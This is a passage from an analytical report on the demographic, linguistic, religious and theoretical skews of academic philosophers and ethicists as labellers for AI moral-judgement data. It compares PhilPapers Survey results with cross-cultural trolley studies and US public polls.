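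The respondents' philosophical backgrounds were just as concentrated. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 called themselves analytic and 113 continental. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, had 407 specialists, while Asian philosophy had 37 and African or Africana philosophy had nine. When Bourget and Chalmers asked respondents which dead philosophers they would name their own approach after, 238 chose Aristotle and seven chose Confucius. The medieval Islamic philosopher Avicenna was among the options, but he doesn't appear in the published ranking, which goes down to philosophers with five supporters.

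The size of this skew depends on the target population. The six countries have roughly 6% of the world's people, so the skew in country of work is about 74 percentage points relative to the world, which is larger than the skew in religion relative to US adults. If the labels are meant to represent US adults, however, the pool has too few Americans, since only 52% of those who gave a nationality were US citizens.

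### Why the survey cannot measure this skew

The 80% figure mostly reflects whom Bourget and Chalmers invited. The six countries also accounted for 80% of the invitations, and response rates did not differ enough between regions to change the balance. Outside those countries, a philosopher needed a publication in English and at least three departmental colleagues who had also published in English. So a department in Cairo with thirty philosophers who write in Arabic and three who have published in English would have received no invitations.

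Bourget and Chalmers excluded philosophers who don't publish in English because they lacked adequate information about them. That reason is sensible, but it means we can't use the survey to estimate what share of the world's philosophers work in English-speaking countries or to learn what the excluded philosophers think.

The choice of questions also favours Western analytic philosophy. Each question had to work as multiple choice and be familiar to at least half of the people invited, and Bourget and Chalmers found it too difficult to include questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions that met both conditions. A question about Confucian ritual could hardly have been familiar enough when four-fifths of the respondents are analytic philosophers. In PhilPapers' list of the 100 questions, the ones about individual philosophers concern Plato, Hume, Kant and Wittgenstein, and the options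 for practical reason are Aristotelian, Humean and Kantian. A Confucian respondent could have written in an alternative answer, but she would not have been asked about the issues on which her tradition is most distinctive. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge "a strong analytic and English-language bias" in both the population and the questions.

### Citations and editorial boards

Citations provide evidence that does not depend on who was invited to take a survey. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, examined recent issues of twelve elite English-language journals. A coder with expertise in philosophy recorded the original language of each of the 3,556 works cited in 93 articles, so an English translation of Kant counted as German. Only 90 citations (3%) were to works first written in another language, and 73% of the articles cited none.

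Most of the cited works not originally written in English are older ones. Of the works written before 1850, 81% were originally in another language, compared with one of the 2,166 published since 2000. The only other languages in the sample were ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian, so these articles cited no work originally written in Chinese, Arabic or Sanskrit, even in translation.

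The journals' editors are nearly as concentrated. Among 562 editorial board members at fifteen elite journals, 96% worked mainly in English-speaking countries. Only four worked in a non-English-speaking country outside Europe. But a leading journal can recruit more widely. At *Synthese*, 13 of the 31 board members were based in non-English-speaking countries.

Philosophers who write in other languages behave differently, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues found when they analysed journals in Chinese, Spanish and several other European languages:

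| Language of the articles | Articles | Cited works in the same language | Cited works in English | Cited works in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 97% | – | 3% |
| Chinese | 208 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Spanish | 312 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Other European languages and Spanish | 96 | 44% | 30% | 26% |

People often cite work they disagree with, so we can't tell from this table whether philosophers in Beijing and Bogotá who read the same English-language work as their colleagues in Boston also share their moral views. If they do, adding them to a labelling pool might change little. The Chinese average also combines two different groups of journals. Three of the fifteen specialise in the history of Chinese philosophy, and 98% of their citations are to works first written in Chinese. The other twelve cite English works more than Chinese ones (44% to 32%). So the Chinese-language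 philosophers who are most likely to have a distinctive outlook are probably the ones with the least connection to philosophy in English.

Philosophers writing in English cite very little work in other languages, and this matters most for rubrics. An ethicist who writes grading criteria can include only considerations she has thought of, and reading is one of her main sources for them. *MoReBench*'s rule against claims that many moral philosophers reject has a similar limitation, since a reviewer will presumably judge what philosophers reject by the ones she knows.

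Citations are still only an indirect measure, and the journals were general ones; specialists in applied ethics may read more widely. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also take no position on whether the insularity is justified, and note that it might be if work in English were of much higher quality. A developer who uses publications to choose labellers should be careful about assuming that it is. Chapman, Contesi and Sandis (2021), in *Unconscious Bias or Deliberate Gatekeeping?*, mention data suggesting that journal submissions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world have very low chances of acceptance. Low acceptance rates could reflect weaker papers, imperfect English or editors' unfamiliarity with the topic, and only the first would be a good reason to leave these philosophers out of a labelling pool.

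### Nationality and moral views within the survey

Among the philosophers the survey reached, nationality is weakly associated with moral views. US nationals are more likely than others to consider capital punishment permissible (a correlation of 0.18) and less likely to favour consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make acts right or wrong (−0.13). European nationals are less likely than others to consider capital punishment (−0.19) or human genetic engineering (−0.13) permissible.

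The next table, which omits "other" answers, gives estimates from the formula used earlier for theism. The estimates assume that about 20% of respondents were European nationals, excluding the British, whom Bourget and Chalmers treat as a separate group.

| View | Group | Estimated share in the group | Estimated share among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment is permissible | US nationals | 26% | 12% |
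| Favours consequentialism | US nationals | 31% | 44% |
| Capital punishment is permissible | European nationals | 4% | 23% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | European nationals | 66% | 79% |

These gaps are large enough to matter to a developer who recruits from a single continent, but they are far too small to explain the difference between philosophers and the public. Even if every philosopher in the pool were a US national, they would call capital punishment permissible only about 26% of the time, compared with the 60% support among US adults mentioned earlier.

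Nationality also seems to matter slightly more here than place of work. Accepting capital punishment has a correlation of 0.18 with US nationality and 0.14 with working in the US. Capital punishment is not on the list of views most strongly correlated with where people took their doctorates, although a correlation of up to about 0.14 could have gone unlisted because fewer people answered that question. Attitudes to the death penalty may therefore depend more on where a philosopher grew up than on where she studied.

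Specialising in continental philosophy is not listed as strongly correlated with answers to any of the survey's questions about what is permissible. This suggests that adding more continental philosophers would not greatly change the labels. But only 95 respondents had this specialism, so their answers on capital punishment could differ from everyone else's by as much as 20 points without the correlation being listed.

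### What weak regional correlations leave open

Bourget and Chalmers did not correct their results for region, partly because region was not strongly correlated with philosophical views. This choice is reasonable for estimating the views of the philosophers they set out to survey, but the lack of a strong correlation in that group does not show that country hardly matters among philosophers in general.

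One reason is that the comparison is mostly between rich Western countries. Nearly nine in ten of the respondents who were not US nationals came from Europe, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The table of nationalities includes countries with as few as five respondents, but not China, India, Japan or Nigeria. If a developer gave US nationals 4% of the weight, roughly their share of the world's population, support for capital punishment would fall to about 12%, but Germans, Britons and Canadians would be representing most of humanity.

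A small group's answers also have to differ greatly from everyone else's before the difference counts as statistically significant. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people who answered the question on capital punishment came from Africa. Their answers would have to differ from everyone else's by nearly 50 percentage points to meet the standard that Bourget and Chalmers used for their lists (*p* < 0.0001).

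The most serious problem is selection, because the survey includes only philosophers who have published in English. To do so, a philosopher usually has to read the English-language literature and address questions that its editors recognise, and often has to have studied abroad. These experiences are likely to make philosophers from different countries more alike. The mostly European sample of Peters and colleagues does not solve this problem, because their questions were about politics and discrimination. A better test would put the same moral cases to philosophers in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish, whether or not they have published in English.

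### Moral judgement across cultures

Research on non-philosophers could support the view that this skew is harmless. If people everywhere make much the same moral judgements about a given case, it hardly matters where the labellers come from. Knobe's review, mentioned earlier, drew a similar conclusion about intuitions in general, though Stich and Machery disputed it.

Much of the evidence comes from the trolley problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, in ten languages. Each visitor judged three versions of the problem. Switch is the standard case described earlier, with one worker on the side track. In Loop, that worker's body stops the trolley, and in Footbridge a bystander pushes a large man into its path. Averaged across countries, 81% favoured acting in Switch,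 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and support followed the same order in every country.

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found that, in every group of cultures studied, people's judgements depended partly on whether the act involved personal force, such as pushing someone. It found no strong association between judgements and how individualist or collectivist people were. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries in the 2022 study were more willing to sacrifice one person by diverting the trolley (Switch) than by pushing someone in front of it (Footbridge).

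This stability extends beyond trolley problems. People tend to judge a wrong less harshly if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found this tendency to roughly the same degree in Seoul and Los Angeles, even though the Koreans were more inclined to blame a wrongdoer's situation and the Americans his character.

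However, countries can rank acts in the same order and still differ greatly in how many people approve of each one, and labels record approval. Awad and colleagues found that participants in the US were much more willing to sacrifice one person than participants in China or Japan. They warn that comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because US participants were among the most willing in the West, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in the East.

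Moral judgments also vary among small non-Western societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. A developer can't predict which way a group's judgments will shift just from knowing that the group is non-Western.

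Some of the variation may reflect what people are willing to say. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily form new relationships (a correlation of 0.67 for Switch, across 23 countries). They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese people how likely they would be to make the sacrifice and how many people out of 100 would find it acceptable. Both groups thought others would accept the sacrifice more readily than they would make it themselves, but the gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely to act in the switch case. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants gave more weight to what others would think. If so, two labellers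 with the same private view might give different labels, especially if their names were attached.

Among philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey who took a side, 83% would switch the trolley and 28% would push the man. They rank the two cases in the same order as everyone else, and the share who would switch is close to that of the website's visitors, but the share who would push is 23 points lower. Some of the difference may arise because the visitors were not typical of their countries, since about a third were young, college-educated men. A developer who checked only whether philosophers and the public rank the cases in the same order would miss this gap.

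Trolley cases are also a poor test of cultural differences because the people on the track are strangers with no families, debts, religion or rank. Loyalty to relatives and obedience to religious law therefore cannot affect the answer. Even some distinctions that seem basic are not universal. Awad and colleagues point out that most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than deliberate ones, but that this distinction matters more in some cultures than in others and disappears in some small societies.

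### Traditions the pool may lack

Confucian ethics, for example, could lead to different labels. On one influential reading, often called role ethics, a person's duties come from her roles as a daughter, parent, friend or official, rather than from principles that apply to everyone. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a governor praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is what uprightness involves.

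Suppose a labeller has to judge this case. A woman discovers her elderly father has been taking money from the shop where he works. The owner has noticed the losses and asks her whether she knows anything. One answer from a language model is that she should tell the truth, because the owner has a right to know and another employee might get the blame. A second answer is that she should say nothing about her father, confront him gently in private, and make sure the money is returned.

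Many ethicists trained in the analytic tradition would probably prefer the answer that advises telling the truth. A Confucian role ethicist might well prefer the other, and regard exposing one's father as a serious moral failure. If she wrote a rubric, she might add a criterion for preserving the relationship between father and daughter, and deduct points from an answer that treated him like any other thief.

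The contrast isn't absolute. Many Western philosophers think we have special duties to our families, and Confucians disagree about how widely the passage applies, for instance whether it covers violent crimes. Her preference might also change if another employee were about to lose his job. The difference may therefore mainly be in how much weight the father's claim gets, which would change scores and rankings more often than verdicts.

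Islamic jurists traditionally sort acts into five categories: obligatory, recommended, neutral, discouraged and forbidden. A labeller who must choose between "permissible" and "impermissible" can't record that an act is discouraged but not forbidden. Labellers from different traditions could also reach different verdicts. Many Muslim jurists hold that charging interest on a loan is forbidden, while an ethicist from another tradition might see nothing wrong with a bank loan at a fair rate and might not think to mention interest in a rubric.

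Ubuntu, a family of southern African views, is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. An ethicist who holds such a view might judge a response to a crime mainly by whether it repairs the relationships the crime damaged. In a case where a teenager has burgled a neighbour's house, she could give a high score to an answer that proposes a meeting between the families and a low score to one that considers only punishment and deterrence.

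Adding specialists in these traditions would not by itself make a pool representative of the people who live where the traditions began. A Christian accountant in Johannesburg, for example, may disagree with much of what academics write about Ubuntu. A survey of residents would represent their views better. Specialists are more useful when a developer wants a model to present the range of reasonable views, since even one specialist can raise a consideration that everyone else would have missed.

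A developer who doesn't seek out specialists in Asian, African or Africana philosophy may recruit none. A random sample of 53 PhilPapers respondents, the size of the *MoReBench* panel, would include no specialist in Asian philosophy about a third of the time, and no specialist in African or Africana philosophy about three-quarters of the time.

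## What predicts a philosopher's moral theory

The traits discussed so far correlate with views on particular questions, such as abortion and capital punishment. But labellers will also meet cases they have never thought about, and may then fall back on a general theory of right and wrong. If religion, politics or gender strongly predicted which theory philosophers hold, a skew in those traits could affect labels on almost any subject.

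### Three theories and their support

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its outcome. Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden because of the kind of act they are, such as keeping a promise or killing an innocent person, even if a different act would have better results. Virtue ethicists hold, roughly, that the right act is what a person of good character would do, someone honest, brave, kind and fair. If a nurse lies to a dying patient about his chances, a consequentialist asks whether the lie leaves people better off overall, a deontologist may object that the patient has a right to the truth, and a virtue ethicist asks what an honest and compassionate nurse would say.

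The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers to choose among these theories and let them endorse more than one:

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

About 15% combined two or more theories, and 18% gave other answers. No theory has a majority, whereas 86% call early abortion permissible and three-quarters lean left. A labelling pool can therefore be very uniform in its traits and politics while its members disagree about the foundations of ethics.

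The balance also depends on which departments a developer recruits from. In the 100 mostly prestigious departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with their 2009 survey, virtue ethics is the least popular of the three theories, with 18.2% choosing it alone, and deontology is the most popular, with 22.5%. These departments have a larger share of analytic philosophers than the full sample, which may partly explain the difference.

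Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. In the survey, 62.1% of respondents accepted or leaned toward realism, and 26.1% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. A realist can hold any of the three theories, and may agree completely with an anti-realist about the nurse. Realism would matter more if a user were told that morality is just a matter of opinion and a labeller had to score that answer.

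### The footbridge case

In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Consequentialism seems to recommend pushing, since one death is a better outcome than five. A deontologist will usually say that it is wrong to kill the man and use his body to stop the trolley.

The survey results partly fit this. Philosophers who accept consequentialism are more likely to say that one ought to push (a correlation of 0.42 among 1,327 respondents). Yet pushing has less support than consequentialism. Only 22.0% of all respondents would push, while 56.0% would not and 22.0% gave other answers.

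The formula used earlier for theism turns the correlation into approximate percentages. Leaving out "other" answers, 37% of respondents accepted consequentialism and 28% would push. The association is then

0.42 × √(0.28 × 0.72) / √(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.39,

which corresponds to about 53% of consequentialists and 14% of everyone else. Even a pool made up entirely of consequentialists would split almost evenly on the case. As with theism, the five-point scores may exaggerate the gap a little.

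A consequentialist might refuse to push for several reasons. About 30% of those who accepted consequentialism also accepted another theory. Some consequentialists think people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and those rules might not permit pushing bystanders off bridges. Others may find their judgement about the case more convincing than the theory. Answers to trolley cases also depend somewhat on the order in which philosophers read them.

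Theory affects verdicts, but a large change in a pool's theories produces only a modest change in its labels. If the share of consequentialists rose by ten points, the share of "push" labels would rise by about four, even in a case that philosophers often use to separate consequentialists from their opponents.

Specialists in ethics differ slightly from other philosophers. Among those who took a side, 49% of specialists in normative ethics (the study of theories like these three) accepted deontology, compared with 37% of other respondents. The specialists were also slightly less willing to push (24% compared with 29%). A developer who recruits only ethicists would probably get labels a little less consequentialist than the survey's overall figures suggest.

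### Yaden and Anderson's survey

*The psychology of philosophy* (Yaden and Anderson, 2021), the survey of 314 philosophers mentioned earlier in connection with gender, is the most direct attempt to find out what predicts philosophers' theories. It starts from William James's view that temperament influences philosophers more strongly than their arguments do. James contrasted "tender-minded" philosophers, who are religious and optimistic and go by principles, with "tough-minded" ones, who are irreligious and pessimistic and go by facts.

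Yaden and Anderson emailed 3,683 people, mostly in highly ranked philosophy programmes, and also advertised the survey online. Of the 589 who began it, 331 finished, and the final sample consisted of 264 professors and 50 postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. About 77% worked in the US. They answered the 30 questions from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which yield 70 separate views, and then a long series of questions about themselves. These covered:

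- personality, using the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism
- numeracy, meaning both confidence with numbers and interest in numerical information
- reflection, using three arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong
- well-being, loneliness, depression and anxiety
- religious and other life-changing experiences
- exercise, meditation, and use of alcohol, marijuana and psychedelics
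- demographic traits, religion and politics.

With so many questions, some correlations will appear by chance, so Yaden and Anderson registered a set of predictions before doing the analysis, including one that consequentialism would correlate positively with numeracy. For the remaining comparisons, they multiplied each *p*-value by 70, the number of views, and called a correlation significant only if the result was below 0.05.

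Few of the registered predictions succeeded, but the one about consequentialism partly did. Consequentialists reported more interest in numerical information (a correlation of 0.22), and virtue ethicists reported less (−0.25). Neither confidence with numbers nor scores on the puzzles predicted consequentialism (both 0.07).

No moral theory correlated significantly with age, gender, ethnicity, income, place of work or any of the five personality traits. Right-leaning politics correlated with several philosophical views, including theism (0.32) and libertarianism in political philosophy (0.36), but not significantly with consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics or moral realism.

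Religion correlated more strongly with moral theory. Philosophers who said that a profound religious experience had changed the direction of their lives were more likely to accept virtue ethics (correlation 0.22) and moral realism (0.21), and less likely to accept consequentialism (−0.21). They were also much more likely to accept theism (0.63). A secular pool may therefore contain somewhat more consequentialists and anti-realists than a religious one, but many religious people have never had this kind of experience.

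The paper's abstract also links the use of psychedelics and marijuana to non-realist views of morality and aesthetics. For morality, the detailed results support this link only for psychedelics, whose use had a correlation of −0.21 with moral realism. Marijuana use was significantly related to views about beauty and laws of nature but not to any view about morality.

### How reliable are these findings?

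The correlation between consequentialism and interest in numbers is more credible than the one between psychedelics and anti-realism, because Yaden and Anderson predicted it in advance. They corrected for the 70 views they tested but not for the roughly 39 traits. A 5% risk of a false result for each trait would produce about two spurious correlations even if no trait were related to any view.

The direction of causation is also unclear. In a comment on Daily Nous' report of the study, Gene Witmer suggests that consequentialism may lead people to care about numbers, since anyone who judges acts by their results needs a way to measure them. The direction makes little difference for predicting labels. If a paid labelling job attracted philosophers whose interest in numbers was one standard deviation above average, consequentialism would be about ten points more common among them than in Yaden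 and Anderson's sample. By the footbridge estimate, this would raise the share of "push" labels by about four points.

The absence of personality effects is uncertain because the questionnaire had only two questions for each of the five traits. Short measures are noisy, which makes real correlations look weaker. Andow's *How do philosophers and nonphilosophers think about philosophy?* reviews earlier research that did find personality effects, including a study by Schulz and others in which extraversion influenced judgements about free will even among experts on the subject. Yaden and Anderson also cite a study of people with philosophy PhDs in which neuroticism was associated with answers to the trolley problem. These studies mostly measure reactions to cases, not acceptance of theories. Since labellers judge cases, personality could affect their labels even if it is unrelated to the theories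 they accept.

The result for reflection may have more to do with philosophers than with consequentialism. Yaden and Anderson cite Byrd and Conway's finding that arithmetic reflection predicts utilitarian tendencies, utilitarianism being the best-known form of consequentialism. Philosophers tend to be more reflective than lay people, as Andow notes, and some may have seen the puzzles before. If most philosophers get nearly all the answers right, the test can hardly distinguish consequentialists from others.

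Some research points to a larger role for such traits. The subtitle of Byrd's *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, which Yaden and Anderson cite, lists reflection, education, personality and other demographic differences as predictors of philosophers' views. This need not conflict with their results, because a survey of 314 people can miss a real but weak predictor.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

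Yaden and Anderson found no significant demographic correlations, while Bourget and Chalmers list dozens. The difference is mainly due to sample size. Yaden and Anderson corrected for 70 comparisons, so a correlation needed an uncorrected *p*-value below 0.05 / 70, or about 0.0007, to count as significant. With 314 people, this requires a correlation of about 0.19 or stronger, which matches the weakest of the other correlations they report as significant.

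Most of the PhilPapers correlations for gender and nationality are weaker than that. The correlation between US nationality and consequentialism, for example, is only −0.13. If that is the true figure, a survey like Yaden and Anderson's would detect it only about one time in seven. Yaden and Anderson acknowledge that their strict standard has a substantial risk of missing real effects. Their results are good evidence against strong demographic effects on moral theory but provide little evidence about weak ones.

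The two surveys also asked different questions. The 2020 survey added questions about capital punishment, eating meat and capitalism, so Yaden and Anderson's participants never answered them. Answers to all three have some association with gender. Of the older moral questions, only the standard trolley problem is on the PhilPapers list of views most strongly correlated with being female. The claim that demographics do not predict philosophers' views is therefore much safer for the questions in the 2009 survey than for the practical questions a labeller is likely to face.

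Yaden and Anderson directly measured whether philosophers lean left or right, which the PhilPapers Survey does not. Their measure helps test whether politics could explain the link between theism and views on abortion. If political leaning were the only connection between the two, their correlation could be no stronger than the correlation between theism and political leaning, which is 0.32, or as high as about 0.42 allowing for sampling error. Both figures are well below the estimated correlation of 0.56 to 0.65 between theism and views on abortion. A single left-right scale therefore probably cannot explain the whole link, though a better measure of social conservatism might explain more of it.

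### How little a few dimensions explain

Perhaps traits predict individual theories poorly because they correlate with broader outlooks, of which each theory is only a part. If so, philosophers' answers should fall into a few large clusters. Bourget and Chalmers looked for such clusters with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation among respondents, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

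The analysis used one answer from nearly every question, 101 in all. The first component explains 12.3% of the variation and combines rationalism (the view that reason can give us knowledge independently of experience) with realism, especially about morality. The second explains 8.8% and seems to reflect a science-friendly outlook. Together, these two leave nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained, and the next four components explain between 2.8% and 4.9% each.

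These figures are not negligible, since each component would explain only about 1% of the variation if the answers were all unrelated. The first explains as much as about twelve separate questions would. But neither component is a moral outlook in the everyday sense, such as a religious-traditional or a secular-egalitarian one. Bourget and Chalmers also warn that the results depend heavily on which questions the survey includes. About half of them concern metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, so a survey on ethics might well produce different and stronger clusters.

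They also tried to predict philosophers' answers from a small number of other answers. They started with theism, the best single predictor at 3.5%, and repeatedly added whichever answer improved the prediction most. Moral realism came second and raised the total to 5.5%. With ten answers the total was 11.9%, and the tenth, virtue ethics, added only 0.6 points. Someone who knew a philosopher's position on all ten would still have to guess at most of her other opinions.

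Some pairs of views correlate much more strongly than these averages suggest. Virtue ethics and an Aristotelian account of practical reason correlate at 0.50, as do deontology and a Kantian account. A philosopher's other theoretical commitments thus predict her moral theory far better than her nationality or gender does. We would expect this if arguments substantially influenced her choice, but it could also arise because students absorb a whole set of views from the same teachers.

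### Traits predict verdicts better than theories

The next table uses the PhilPapers lists of strongest correlations to compare theories with practical questions. A dash means that none of the three theories is on the list for that trait.

| Trait | Strongest listed correlation with a moral theory | Strongest listed correlation with a practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | – | −0.65 (abortion is permissible) |
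| Specialism in philosophy of religion | – | −0.42 (abortion is permissible) |
| Later year of birth | – | 0.27 (favours veganism) |
| US nationality | −0.13 (consequentialism) | 0.18 (capital punishment is permissible) |
| Being female | – | −0.16 (eating meat is permissible) |

A dash means that any correlation was too weak to make the list. The list that covers theism stops at about 0.35, so theists could still differ noticeably from atheists in their theories, as the results on religious experience suggest. The lists for the other traits go down to between 0.11 and 0.13, so any correlations missing from them are weak.

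The row for philosophy of religion shows that its specialists, most of whom are theists, are far less likely than other philosophers to call abortion permissible, yet their choice of moral theory is not very different. This is probably because the theories leave most practical questions open. Two deontologists may agree that it is wrong to kill an innocent person but disagree about whether an embryo is a person. If one of them believes that God gives each human being a soul at conception, she will count the embryo as a person without changing her moral theory. Similarly, two consequentialists may disagree about eating meat because they disagree about how much a chicken can suffer.

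When a trait influences verdicts only through theory, its effect is small. By the earlier estimate, consequentialism is 13 percentage points less common among US nationals than among others. Given the 39-point gap on the footbridge case, the share of "push" labels would differ by about five points (0.13 × 0.39) between an all-American pool and one with no Americans.

A developer who recruits equal numbers of consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists will probably get a better range of reasons, which is valuable in a rubric. But no moral theory is on the list of views that correlate strongly with opinions on abortion, so a pool balanced this way could still call early abortion permissible about as often as philosophers do now.

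## Which moral outlooks would be overweighted

The moral theories a pool of philosophers accepts are only a rough guide to the labels it would produce, so it makes more sense to compare philosophers' verdicts directly with the public's. This also avoids double counting overlapping traits, because the total gap already includes the effects of religion, politics, gender and country, along with any effect of philosophical training.

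### Philosophers and US adults

Three polls published in 2026 asked US adults what they consider morally wrong, which is closer to the philosophers' questions than asking what the law should be. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports an online survey of 3,554 people in July. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) covers a wider range of issues, including eating meat. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 people by telephone in May and put each moral issue to about 750 of them.

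The table compares these polls with the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. The ratio is the philosophers' percentage divided by the public's.

| View | Philosophers | US adults | Poll | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment is wrong | 75.1% | 28% | Oliphant and Cerda | 2.7 |
| Capital punishment is wrong | 75.1% | 39% | Gallup | 1.9 |
| Capital punishment is permissible | 17.7% | 68% | Oliphant and Cerda | 0.26 |
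| Capital punishment is permissible | 17.7% | 52% | Gallup | 0.34 |
| Eating meat is wrong | 44.9% | 4% at most | Pew Research Center | 11 or more |
| Eating meat is permissible | 48.0% | 96% | Pew Research Center | 0.5 |
| Abortion is permissible | 81.7% | 49% | Gallup | 1.7 |
| Abortion is wrong | 13.1% | 41% | Gallup | 0.32 |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 64.2% | – | – | – |
| We should revise gender categories | 50.9% | – | – | – |
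| We should preserve gender categories | 20.4% | – | – | – |
| Socialism is preferable to capitalism | 53.0% | – | – | – |

A dash means that none of the three polls has a closely matching question.

The two polls on capital punishment differ partly because they reached people in different ways. Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same times in 2019 and 2020, and Oliphant and Cerda report that support for the death penalty was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, perhaps because some people are reluctant to admit their support to an interviewer. Philosophers also answered online, so Pew is the better comparison in that respect. But Pew asked about "a crime like murder", while Gallup asked about the death penalty in general, as the philosophers' survey did. The true ratio probably lies between the ratios the two polls give.

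The ratio of philosophers' disapproval to the public's is by far the largest for eating meat. In Pew's survey, 96% said that eating meat is morally acceptable or that it is not a moral issue, so at most 4% think it wrong. Among philosophers, 26.5% favoured vegetarianism and 18.4% veganism.

Public opinion about animals varies considerably with the question asked. Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* reports that 35.6% of participants would like an end to all animal farming. This figure is hard to take at face value, because Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman (2026), in *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?*, found that only 5% of US adults never eat meat or fish, so most people who want to end animal farming must still eat its products. Still, many people who don't object to eating chicken might condemn a particular farm if a case described it in enough detail, which would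 narrow the gap between their labels and philosophers'.

### Genetic engineering, gender and socialism

Gallup's questions are only loosely related to human genetic engineering. It finds that 59% of US adults consider medical research on stem cells from human embryos acceptable, and 9% consider cloning humans acceptable. The philosophers' figure for genetic engineering, 64.2%, is 1.1 times the first figure and seven times the second, so the ratio depends almost entirely on which Gallup question is used.

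The philosophers' figure is a little high. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for volunteers, gender and specialism, the share calling genetic engineering permissible fell from 58.8% to 53.1%, and the share calling it impermissible rose from 17.8% to 19.8%. These are percentages of all respondents, including those who skipped the question.

Philosophers were asked whether to preserve, revise or eliminate gender categories such as "man" and "woman". Gallup asked US adults about changing one's gender, which 57% call morally wrong and 38% acceptable. The two questions are different, since someone who wants to keep the categories may not object to a person moving between them, and someone who wants to abolish them may think that such a move takes them too seriously. Even so, it would be surprising if only a fifth of the public wanted to preserve gender categories when well over half object to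 changing gender. Traditional views of gender are almost certainly underrepresented among philosophers, but we can't tell by how much.

The uncorrected figures also make philosophers look more traditional on gender than they are. After the same correction, support for preserving gender categories fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, and support for eliminating them rose from 13.8% to 18.7%.

Support for socialism is equally hard to compare. Many American liberals prefer capitalism, so dividing the philosophers' 53% by the liberals' share of the public would exaggerate the difference.

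### Do ethicists differ from other philosophers?

A developer who wants moral labels will probably hire ethicists rather than logicians. Ethicists are slightly further from the public on eating meat than their colleagues are. Bourget and Chalmers report that 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. With about 350 specialists, this difference could easily be due to chance. But a 2021 study by Schwitzgebel and others, which Bourget and Chalmers cite, found a larger gap, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rating meat-eating negatively on a numerical scale. The scale may explain some of the difference between the studies, because a philosopher can think that eating meat is somewhat bad without thinking it impermissible.

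Even a small difference matters when a pool is almost evenly split. Among all philosophers who took a side, about 48% condemn eating meat. Among specialists who took a side, the figure is about 52%, assuming they gave "other" answers as often as everyone else. Recruiting from the relevant specialism would then change the majority view from "permissible" to "impermissible".

Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and biology, are another likely source of labels. For *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson and colleagues contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the field's main US conference or belonged to a US training programme, and 824 (48%) completed the survey. They found the field far less diverse than the US population and less diverse than other academic disciplines. A second survey received responses from 200 people in an international group of bioethics journal authors and editors.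 Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compared its results with those of the US survey in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*.

The next table compares both groups of bioethicists with Gallup's US adults.

| View | Bioethicists | Survey of bioethicists | US adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty is wrong | 85.5% | International | 39% | 2.2 |
| Abortion is permissible | 87% | US | 49% | 1.8 |
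| Doctors may help patients end their lives | 59% | US | 49% | 1.2 |
| Medical testing on animals is wrong | 13.5% | International | 48% | 0.28 |

Bioethicists differ from the public in the same direction as philosophers on the death penalty and abortion, but are fairly close to the public on assisted dying. More surprisingly, the last row suggests that they are much less strict than the public about animal experiments. The wording exaggerates this difference, since the bioethicists' statement was that it is wrong to use *any* animals in biomedical research, and a person could reject that while objecting to most actual experiments. 52% of the same bioethicists rejected the use of chimpanzees and other great apes. Even so, some kinds of ethicist may be no more protective of animals than the public. Many bioethicists work alongside medical researchers, and a pool of them could make labels on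 animal testing more permissive, while a pool of moral philosophers could make labels on meat stricter.

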